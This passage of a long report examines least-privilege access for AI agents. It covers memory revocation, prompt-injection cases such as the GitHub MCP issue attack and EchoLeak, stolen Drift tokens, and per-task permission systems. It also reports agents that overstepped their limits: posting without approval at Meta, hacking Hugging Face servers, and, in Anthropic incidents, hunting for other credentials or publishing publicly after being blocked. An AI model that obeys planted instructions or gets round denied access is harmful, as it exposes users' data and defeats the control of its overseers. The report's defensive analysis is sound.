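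For ordinary users, it matters more whether the index applies changes to permissions. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes two designs. One searches everything and then discards the results a user isn't allowed to see. The other keeps a separate index for each combination of roles, so it stores a shared document several times. If the first design filters results using a saved copy of the permissions, it can keep returning a document to a user who has lost access until somebody updates that copy. With the second, an administrator has to remove the document from every index that should no longer contain it.

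If a system marks a record as revoked but doesn't check the mark, it can keep returning the record to agents, which may then act on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old company policy and the policy that replaced it. For example, the old policy might let one reviewer approve a software release, while the new one forbade this. Two systems, Graphiti and a version of mem0 with its usual filter switched off, always returned the old policy and ranked it above the new one. Agents using them followed the old policy in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). When the researchers made the systems filter out revoked records, the agents never followed the old policy.

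That filter works only if the system has marked the record. When Shen and colleagues supplied policy changes as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of nine scenarios. Mem0 and two other systems never did. These experiments covered outdated policies, not documents that somebody had lost permission to read, but an index that ignores marks on outdated policies could also ignore marks showing that permission has been withdrawn.

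### Leaks between users and tasks

In a shared memory, a missing check can expose one user's information to another even if nobody's permissions have changed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) disclosed a fault in a service that stored memories for several groups of agents. A low-trust agent could fetch another group's record if it had the record's identifier, because the service checked only that both groups belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed the fault on 31 May 2026, and none of 36 later attempts succeeded.

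*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between simulated users to searches over a shared pool of memories. Separating each user's memories, filtering them by owner, or checking the owner before using a result could each block the leak. None of these would have helped in Cardiff, because the guide belonged to the whole sales team. The system would also have needed a record that the guide drew on a document the team could not read.

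Information can also pass from one of a user's tasks to the next. In tests of web-browsing agents, *AgentTell* (2026) found that the agents recorded a secret in memory in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it, and in 25.5% when it did not. In both cases, agents that had recorded the secret later leaked it more than 80% of the time. Keeping unneeded secrets out of memory would prevent some leaks, but not leaks of secrets that an earlier task required.

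### Logs, sub-agents and training

Detailed logs help a firm discover heavy reading by an agent, but they can also contain what the agent read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests removing sensitive fields, keeping logs for less time and permanently deleting some kinds of events. Each of these makes incidents harder to investigate. A firm that kept full logs for a year could work out how the salesman learned of the closure, but its administrators could also read about the closure in the logs.

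Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that leaves a job in a queue before its owner cancels the task and revokes its credential. Another program can still pick up the job and complete it. In their simulations, cancelling the task or withdrawing the permission at its source did not stop an action that the agent had already scheduled. The service that carried out the action also had to reject the old permission. An agent may likewise give part of its work to *sub-agents*, each with its own context. A sub-agent that had received the Cardiff plan could keep using it after the main agent had stopped.

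If a company trains a model on its agents' conversations, some of the information in them may end up in the model. Training makes small changes to billions of numbers, so there is no separate record of the information to delete. The model may never repeat any of the documents, but this is hard to prove. Researchers have developed *unlearning* methods, which train a model to stop giving particular information. But *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that five of six models that had gone through unlearning gave better answers about the supposedly forgotten material when they were connected to a memory. A company would therefore have to remove the information from both the model and the memory.

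### What happens when users delete their data

AI assistants have controls for viewing and deleting memories, but these do not always work fully. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five products in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people, gave each 83 unusual personal details that would be hard to guess, and described them to the assistants. They then deleted all memories and past conversations and asked about the details again.

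| Product | Average rate at which details still appeared after deletion |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% |
| Replika | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 3.7% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

The details included health problems and sexual orientation. Each test used the same person's account, so the tests did not show leaks to other users. The tests did not cover paid versions, and the companies may have changed their products since.

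Users also could not see everything the assistants had stored. Before deletion, asking specific questions revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the list of memories each product displayed. All five products had memory on by default. Jarin and colleagues found that the companies' policies were unclear about retention periods and often about what was stored. In another test, Gemini included 59 of the details at least once in emails it wrote to outsiders, although the user had not mentioned them in those conversations.

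Software for developers can also behave differently from its description. The paper that introduced mem0 says the software deletes a memory that newer information contradicts, but Shen and colleagues found that it kept such memories. Ameur and colleagues found that when a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into a separate history file. In one test, they deleted 20 memories, and the file still contained six secrets.

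### How people compare

Employees, too, remember what they have read, and organisations have always accepted this risk. When the personnel department removed the sales manager's access on day 3, she still knew that the Cardiff office would close.

But people remember imprecisely. The sales manager might recall the closure and forget the date, the cost and the names of the staff affected, while an agent's notes can preserve all of them exactly. People can also copy and search the notes, but not her memory. If the salesman asked her about the autumn, she would probably realise that she shouldn't tell him, whereas the agent's guide gave no sign that the closure was confidential.

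The firm can also bind the sales manager with a confidentiality agreement, and dismiss or sue her if she breaks it. An agent can't lose its job or pay damages, so any penalty falls on the people and companies responsible for it. But a firm that controls an agent's memory can inspect and edit that memory, which it can't do with the sales manager's.

### Discarding the context

An agent can also completely forget what it has read. In ordinary use, reading does not change a model's weights, so if a firm discards the context and every other copy, the next session starts with no trace of the last one. A human consultant who compared two companies' confidential price lists would remember some of the prices, but an agent could report only whether the lists overlap and then lose everything else it had read.

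This could ease the Chinese Wall rule, under which a firm advising five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. One model could work for all five clients in separate sessions, with nothing passing between them. Parkinson and colleagues propose a permission system with a similar boundary. What an agent has read restricts what else it may access until its session ends, because information in a context "outlives the authority that reads it". They assume that the firm discards the agent's memory and caches along with the context.

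The advantage disappears if the agent saves notes, if its logs or sub-agents keep the text, or if the provider trains a model on the session. Firms also have a reason to let agents keep memories, because an agent that forgets its documents has to reread them for each task. At late-2026 prices, rereading about 620 documents with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost around $3.60 per task, which is cheap for work on a confidential merger but expensive for answering a customer's question about a delivery.

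Discarding the context also leaves the agent's output in place. If the agent writes a full report for each car maker and one analyst reads all five, she will know all five clients' plans, and the firm will need to apply the Chinese Wall rule to her.

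## How has excess access by agents led to harm?

An unnecessary permission does harm only when it is used, which has happened with AI agents in three ways. An outsider can steer the agent by planting instructions in text it reads. The agent can make a mistake or go beyond its task with no attacker involved. Or a thief can steal the agent's credentials and use all the access they provide without interacting with the model.

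The best-known cases of steering an agent are demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack was possible but not that anyone lost data. Stolen credentials, however, have caused large, confirmed losses.

### The confused deputy

People got programs to misuse their permissions long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

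Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory. The staff therefore gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to open the file and overwrote it, and Tymshare lost its billing records.

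The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. Hardy called it a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority for somebody else's purpose. He noted that the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when somebody later gave the compiler more access.

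Least privilege would have protected the billing records, because the compiler needed to write to only one file in the directory. It would not have removed the confusion, because a user could still have named the statistics file as the output and overwritten it. Hardy proposed capabilities to fix this. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, which would both identify the file and authorise writing to it.

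An AI agent is easier to misdirect than Tymshare's compiler was, because anyone whose text reaches the agent can ask for any action in ordinary language, whereas the compiler's user could choose only a file name.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that agents are most exposed to data theft when they combine access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in that content to fetch the data and send it. Models can't reliably tell whose instruction they are following, because the user's request and the attacker's text reach them as one sequence of tokens.

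An assistant that handles email has all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply. An agent without an email tool may still be able to send data out, for example by writing the data into the address of an image on an outside server and then loading the image.

The trifecta resembles the toxic combinations that banks look for in staff permissions, because each part can be justified separately. All three parts can belong to N, the set of permissions the job requires. If a firm wants an agent to answer customers' emails using their account details, the firm can't remove any of the three without changing the job, but it can still limit how much private data the agent can reach.

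The trifecta also covers only data theft. If an agent reads untrusted text and can delete files, an attacker can do damage even if the agent has no way to send data out.

Willison listed 17 examples of such attacks, starting with one on ChatGPT in April 2023 and including others on Slack and Amazon Q. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This protects the data, although the model may still follow planted instructions. But users can recreate the trifecta by combining tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can prevent that.

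### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the security company carried out on its own demonstration account in May 2025. The account had several private repositories and a public repository containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue on a public GitHub repository, so the researchers filed an issue containing instructions for an agent.

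Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see it. The proposal revealed the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The task required permission only to read the issues in one repository, but the agent's token let it read and change all of the owner's repositories. The attack would have failed if the token had excluded the private repositories, because the agent would have had nothing to reveal. It would also have failed if the token had been read-only, because the agent could not have published anything on GitHub.

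By default, the agent's software asked the user to confirm each action, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

Invariant Labs found no fault in the code that connected the agent to GitHub, and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The company recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, but warned that tokens with fixed permissions can hinder useful work. It also recommended its own monitoring products.

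That August, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys. The scan probably would not recognise other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explained how researchers at Aim Labs had discovered it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email could make Copilot include confidential information in its answer, in a form that the employee's browser would send to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

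Aim Labs built a working attack on EchoLeak, a serious flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and both companies made it public in June, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, so there are no known losses.

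Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, as well as internal SharePoint sites. What it needed depended on her question. If she asked about a supplier's contract, it might need only the contract itself. Limiting Copilot to that document would have protected everything else, but the attacker could still have stolen the contract.

Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's settings could have prevented the attack. Copilot did not need to read the outsider's email or cause anything to be sent outside the company to answer a question about the contract, but customers had no setting to remove those two abilities.

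Ravia argues that the attack broke least privilege because an "underprivileged email" from outside the company could draw on its internal data. This makes Copilot a confused deputy, because the outsider used Copilot's access. An access matrix would not reveal the problem, because it has a row for the employee but none for the emails she receives.

### Stolen tokens from a sales chat agent

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales. Many firms had connected it to Salesforce with OAuth tokens that let it read their customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025. According to CyberScoop, Google, where the researchers worked, knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

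Salesforce accepted the thieves' requests because they came with valid tokens, so the thieves did not have to trick Drift's model. One of their queries asked for up to 10,000 customer support cases. A sales agent probably has to look up a visitor's account and record new leads, but it seems unlikely to need bulk exports of support cases. Limiting the tokens to the records Drift used would have reduced the loss, and a read quota would have slowed the thieves, though neither would have stopped them from stealing the tokens.

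Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. The thieves searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. If a support case contains a password, anyone who can read the case also has a way into whatever the password opens. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority applies here, because a complete list of Drift's permissions would not have shown what else a thief could reach by using them.

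A narrower grant limited one part of the theft. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email integration, which they used on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not reach other accounts at the same companies with these tokens, which worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known theft.

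### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, The Information reported a case at Meta that involved no attacker. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The agent's answer was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

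The agent did not need permission to post, because its task was to analyse a question for one engineer. If it had only been able to draft a reply, the engineer could have spotted the mistake before posting, but might also have missed it and posted the same advice.

Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that Meta pointed out the agent had made no technical changes itself. A person made the change that exposed the data, using permissions their job may well have required. The agent's advice caused the damage, so reducing its access to the data would not have helped. An employee also said that other security problems had made the incident worse, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

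### Agents that break into systems

In other incidents in 2026, agents got into systems without permission. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, described a July break-in by an "autonomous AI agent system" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios added that Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

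This failure differs from over-entitlement. Hugging Face had not granted the agents access to its internal systems, so it had no excess permissions to revoke. Narrower permissions could still help. A company testing an agent can withhold internet access unless the test requires it. The owner of the target system can restrict what each program and account can access, so that an intruder who takes over one of them gains less.

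eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* recommended limited privileges and short-lived credentials for that purpose. Its other recommendations, such as checking untrusted datasets before processing them and watching for suspicious code, had little to do with permissions.

### How often do agents exceed their scope?

The most quoted figure on how common such problems are comes from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), compiled for the security company Cequence Security. Mascellino (2026) reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that agents had acted outside their "intended scope" at 65% of the organisations. The article also reported that 29% had seen a measurable impact and another 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. These last two figures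 add up to almost exactly 65%, so more than half of the organisations in that 65% may have had only near-misses.

"Outside their intended scope" could describe an agent that opened one unnecessary file or one that deleted a database. The 65% is also a share of organisations, not agents. If a firm had 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of exceeding its scope in a year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A large share of organisations could therefore be affected even if individual agents rarely exceed their scope.

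*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported on a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said AI could now decide and act by itself in cases that required human approval a year earlier. This could be true of an organisation that had dropped approval for only a few minor actions, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% let agents act freely. Zorz named no sponsor for the survey but quoted an executive of the security company Illumio at length.

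Three-quarters of these organisations had experienced an AI-related security issue "or warning sign" in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had reached data it should not have seen. The second figure is closer to measuring the harm that least privilege is meant to prevent, but it doesn't show whether the agents had been given too much access or had got around their limits.

In both surveys, respondents gave more reassuring answers to broad questions than to specific ones:

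| Survey | Broad answer | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed | 32.7% gave agents access according to least privilege |
| EMA | 86.7% required every agent to have its own identity | 54.5% enforced this |
| Survey of 1,100 | 84% said they could see how AI accessed data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent took |

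The 94% figure is the least convincing, because most of these organisations did not base each agent's permissions on what its tasks required.

Respondents could also report only the incidents they had noticed. In the EMA survey, just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. Their organisations may have had incidents that they never discovered, while organisations with better monitoring may report more incidents because they find more. The surveys also did not compare agents with employees or ordinary software, which exceed their intended scope too.

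Even with a perfect count of incidents, researchers would need to know which permissions each agent used and whether its task required them. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong customer record may have needed permission to delete records.

The surveys suggest why excess access persists. Only a quarter of the 1,100 respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations find those limits hard to define for a new agent and don't want to disrupt useful work. He said they plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

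Some agents keep their access after their work has ended. In the EMA survey, 30% of agent pilots had stopped for good or been paused indefinitely, and many of them still had credentials and access to live systems. An agent with no remaining task needs no permissions, so its owner could withdraw them all without working out which to keep.

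## Can an agent's permissions be cut to fit each task?

A working agent, unlike an abandoned one, needs some permissions, and the right ones change with every request. Several research teams have built systems that work out a new set of permissions for each task. Most follow a similar sequence:

1. The user makes a request, such as "Summarise Dana's email about the budget."
2. A model or another program turns the request into a policy, which sets out what the agent may do.
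3. The system gives the agent a short-lived credential, or a list of tools, that matches the policy.
4. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, a separate program compares the call with the policy and blocks it if it doesn't fit.
5. If the agent needs more access, a person or a program has to approve a wider policy.
6. When the task ends, the system withdraws the permissions.

*Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, from the documentation of the open-source authorisation system OpenFGA, also describes agents that begin with no permissions and receive only what a task requires.

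The check in step 4 runs outside the model, in a program that looks up the tool's name in a list. A planted instruction might lead the model to try to forward Dana's email, but it has no effect on the check.

Designers can easily neglect step 6. As *CreepScope* (2026) puts it, "pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties". Suppose an agent gets permission to send one reply and keeps that permission afterward. If it tries to send an email a week later, when its task is only to read, the call will still pass the check.

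### Where a system can narrow access

A system can narrow access at several levels. For Dana's email, the limits might look like this:

| Level | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | Search, read and summarise, but not send or delete |
| Each call | One search, then one read |
| Arguments (the details of a call) | Only messages from Dana with "budget" in the subject |
| Data returned | The text of the message, without its attachments |
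| Delegation | A sub-agent may read this message and nothing else |

Many developers choose which tools an agent gets but don't limit how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but did not, by default, authorise each call. An agent with a payment tool could then pay any amount to anybody. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people developing agent products, only 9 of 35 had controlled which data and tools their agents could access.

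Delegation needs its own limit because the agent chooses both what to hand over and how much access to request for it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which sets the maximum access for the whole task before a coding agent reads any of the project's text. Sub-agents get their access from within that maximum, so text planted in the project can't raise it.

### A read-only task that grows

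Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested on two sets of simulated attacks, restricts both tools and arguments. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. At first the agent only has to find the email, so a model writes a policy with one rule:

```
allow search_emails
    when sender = alice@gmail.com
    and subject = "TODOs for the week"
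```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In her email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The original request mentioned neither task, so the model proposes rules for reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack details and posting a message.

A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then compares the two policies. Progent applies the new policy automatically only if it allows no calls that the current one forbids. The current policy doesn't allow reading emails or posting to Slack, so adding these permissions requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. Progent applies this change immediately because it only removes permissions.

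One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this leads the model to propose a rule for sending email, the solver will detect a new permission and Progent will require approval again. But Alice's legitimate instructions also arrived in an email and required new permissions, and the solver can't determine whether a wider policy is justified.

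### Permissions chosen without a model

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) describe a system that calculates which permissions to give an agent. It takes the agent's plan, looks up which permissions each step accepts in the service's published documentation, and weights each permission by the number of operations it allows. It then picks the set with the lowest total weight that covers every step. The best set isn't always obvious, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations accept more than one permission.

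If the agent lacks any permission in the set, MiniScope prompts the user to grant it once, for the session or always, or to deny it. The agent receives a temporary token for the session and never has access to the user's real credentials.

Zhu and colleagues used the same calculation to examine the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, although ChatGPT's interface described it as read-only.

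Counting operations gives reading a record the same weight as deleting one. A permission set that allows fewer operations can therefore rank better even if it permits many more kinds of change.

Iyer and Babu's *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) distinguishes between kinds of operation. In its system, risk-aware causal gating, people label each tool as low, medium or high risk and list what must happen before the agent can see it. An agent summarising Dana's email never sees a tool for sending or deleting. An agent replying to her sees the sending tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

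The system also picks the agent's route to its goal. It scores each route by adding the number of steps to a risk penalty multiplied by a setting called λ, and picks the route with the lowest score. A high-risk tool has a penalty of 4. Suppose one route takes a single high-risk step and another takes four safe ones. If λ is 2, the risky route scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the safe one scores 4, so the system picks the safe one. If λ is 0.5, the risky route scores 3 and the system picks it, but the high-risk tool stays hidden because nothing has authorised it, so the agent gets stuck.

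### A bank that checks the arithmetic

MiniScope can't distinguish a $100 payment from a $10,000 one if both need the same permission. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PAuth, in which each service independently determines which calls the user's request implies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. She signs the request so that the agent can't alter it. Chase's own model translates the request into code, and ordinary software turns the code into a rule. Citi then sends a digitally signed balance of $1,200. Chase verifies the signature, checks that the balance is over $1,000 and calculates a quarter of it, $300. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user first.

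PAuth limits what the agent can do, but it exposes the user's request to more parties, because each service needs the full text to check it. If the user also asks the agent, in the same request, to email her sister about a diagnosis, her bank could learn about the diagnosis.

### How well the four systems work

Their tests used different tasks and attacks, so the results don't rank the systems.

| System | What sets the policy | Test | Attack success before and after | Tasks lost |
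|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each task | AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | A model, for each task | ASB | 70.3% to 3.9% | Little change |
| MiniScope | A calculation from published permissions | Invented requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured |
| PAuth | Each service's model and software | AuthBench | No single earlier rate; 0 of 634 wrong calls passed | 29 of 100 tasks needed extra approval |
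| Risk-aware causal gating | Labels written by people | RiskGate | 25% to 0% | None if λ = 2; half of those needing authorisation if λ = 0.5 |

Progent's results are the most informative because Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every request for wider permissions. The first policy, left unchanged, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Manual review reduced it to 0%, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would always refuse a malicious address. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

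The drop from 25% to 0% for causal gating reflects the design of the test more than the behaviour of the models. The comparison system showed the agent a dangerous tool too early in 20 of the 80 tasks, and all seven models had the same 25% rate. Causal gating hid the tool, so no model could call it. Hiding a tool does prevent early calls, but it doesn't prevent misuse after the system reveals the tool.

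PAuth's score was perfect, but Sharma and colleagues counted a call as blocked if PAuth referred it to the user, so the protection still depends on the user's answer.

### Vague and manipulated requests

A policy can't be more precise than the request behind it. One of the 29 tasks that PAuth could not authorise by itself was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". A narrow policy would block this task, while a broad one would let the agent add her to every channel. PAuth authorised the task once the researchers had rewritten it to name her and the two channels. All 100 tasks passed after this kind of rewriting, but users who have to specify every detail may save little effort by using an agent.

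Models also make mistakes when the request is clear. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the agent's plan and the full list of permissions. Three commercial models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. In the earlier command-line tests, the policies that models wrote also sometimes allowed too much and sometimes too little. Progent's model had an easier task on AgentDojo because it mostly had to name tools rather than predict which files a program would access.

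An attacker may also be able to influence the request itself. Progent's design assumes that the user's request is harmless, but Zhu and colleagues point out that people include text from web pages and messages in their requests. If a user pastes in a customer's complaint that contains an instruction to delete all emails, a model that writes the policy from the whole request may permit deletion, and the agent could then delete the emails without violating its policy.

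PAuth has a similar weakness when a request refers to a file. If the user wants a report sent to the third address in her contacts file, the agent can look up the address, insert it into the request and highlight it for her to confirm. If an attacker has changed the file, the main protection is her glance at the highlighted address. Causal gating fails if planted text can forge the record that a recipient has been confirmed.

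*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on related grounds. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and hostile text in a tool's results may loosen those policies during an update. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but somebody can still approve the change.

### Users approve almost everything

In all these systems, a person settles any question the software can't. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts.

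That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If only one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97% and gives better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

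The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic used the study to justify a change to its product. Still, the decline within sessions is a problem for any system that asks often. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the user's habits, or 90 to 300 prompts per 500 requests. Progent would probably ask less often, since only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

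Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second model. Low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing those in the current project, go ahead without this check. For anything else, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of the agent's tools because they might contain planted instructions.

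A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 8.5% for the first pass alone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It did less well on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

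Auto mode also leaves the agent's underlying permissions unchanged. If the second model misses a dangerous action, the agent can do whatever the user's account allows. Progent and causal gating would still block the action if it were outside the policy.

People may be better at reviewing whole plans than individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of the permission requests. Some of them probably just wanted a different approach, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans. An approval system might therefore work better if it requested approval once for the whole task instead of for each step.

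### What organisations were told to do in 2026

Microsoft's July guidance recommends keeping an agent's identity the same from task to task and putting time limits on its permissions. The agent has a minimal role by default, gets more access for a particular task and then returns to the minimal role, much like just-in-time access for engineers. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice. It also recommends that services recheck permissions on every call and that organisations practise shutting an agent off.

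The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, takes a similar approach. Under the 2026 rules, as Xu describes them, an agent should start with minimal permissions and request more when it needs them. Servers must also recognise that a broad permission can include narrower ones. This helps when one permission contains another, but it can't determine which of two sets of permissions is smaller when neither contains the other.

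US government guidance was less specific, since NIST had yet to outline its planned controls for agents in October 2026.

Guidance also doesn't show what organisations have in place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and challenge it afterwards. One likely reason is the effort involved. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that organisations need systems to issue and manage narrow credentials, which can complicate work, and that a mistake in a policy can break a task or open a new security hole.

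### Are agents easier to restrict than employees?

Least privilege may work better for agents than it has for people. A firm can't hire a new employee for every task, but it can create a new identity for an agent in moments. An agent won't resent being denied access or complain to its manager. It can also help write its own access policy, which few employees have the time or knowledge to do.

MiniScope gets much of the first advantage without a new identity, by using a token that expires at the end of the session. Microsoft prefers a stable identity because the organisation has to manage the agent for as long as it exists. A new identity also doesn't erase what the agent has saved in its notes.

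The evidence on refusals is mixed. When Progent blocks a call, it returns an explanation, and the agent can usually carry on with the rest of its task. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically has to retry once after a mistaken block. An employee mistakenly denied access might wait months for it or borrow a colleague's password.

But agents also look for ways around obstacles. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent that failed to log in searched through settings and files for other credentials. In another, an agent tried to publish a report on a public website after failing to upload it to an internal drive. This fits the experiments in which agents turned to more powerful tools after errors. Refusing an agent access therefore protects a system only if the agent can't reach another credential or route.

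Models can already help write policies, as Progent's results show, and their errors are sometimes small. In Zhu and colleagues' test, on tasks involving several applications, GPT-5 allowed on average 12% more operations than necessary, while Qwen3-30B, a small open model, allowed 119% more. Newer models will probably do better, but even a better model can't identify the Slack channels a user considers necessary without information from her or another source.

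### Reading gets less attention

Most of these systems restrict changes more tightly than reading. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every AgentDojo task. Iyer and Babu labelled searching and reading as low risk and required no authorisation for them. Auto mode lets Claude Code read files without consulting the second model. The lower attack success rates therefore show that fewer planted instructions led to harmful actions, but reveal little about how much the agents read unnecessarily.

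MiniScope and PAuth check whether an agent has permission to read, but MiniScope can only choose among the permissions a service offers. If the narrowest suitable one covers the whole mailbox, an agent that needs one message from Dana can read all the others too. Progent can set narrower limits. In the example with Alice's email, its policy lets the agent read only the 20 most recent messages, which would be 0.1% of a 20,000-message mailbox.

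An agent's permissions cannot be cut to fit a task such as finding every email about a disputed invoice. Even a perfect policy would let the agent read messages about salaries, illnesses and planned redundancies as it searched.

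## Can the use of information be limited after an agent has read it?

An agent looking for every email about a disputed invoice has to read many unrelated messages, but the firm can still restrict how the agent uses what it reads. For example, the firm could let the agent read the whole mailbox but report its findings only to the mailbox's owner.

### The confinement problem

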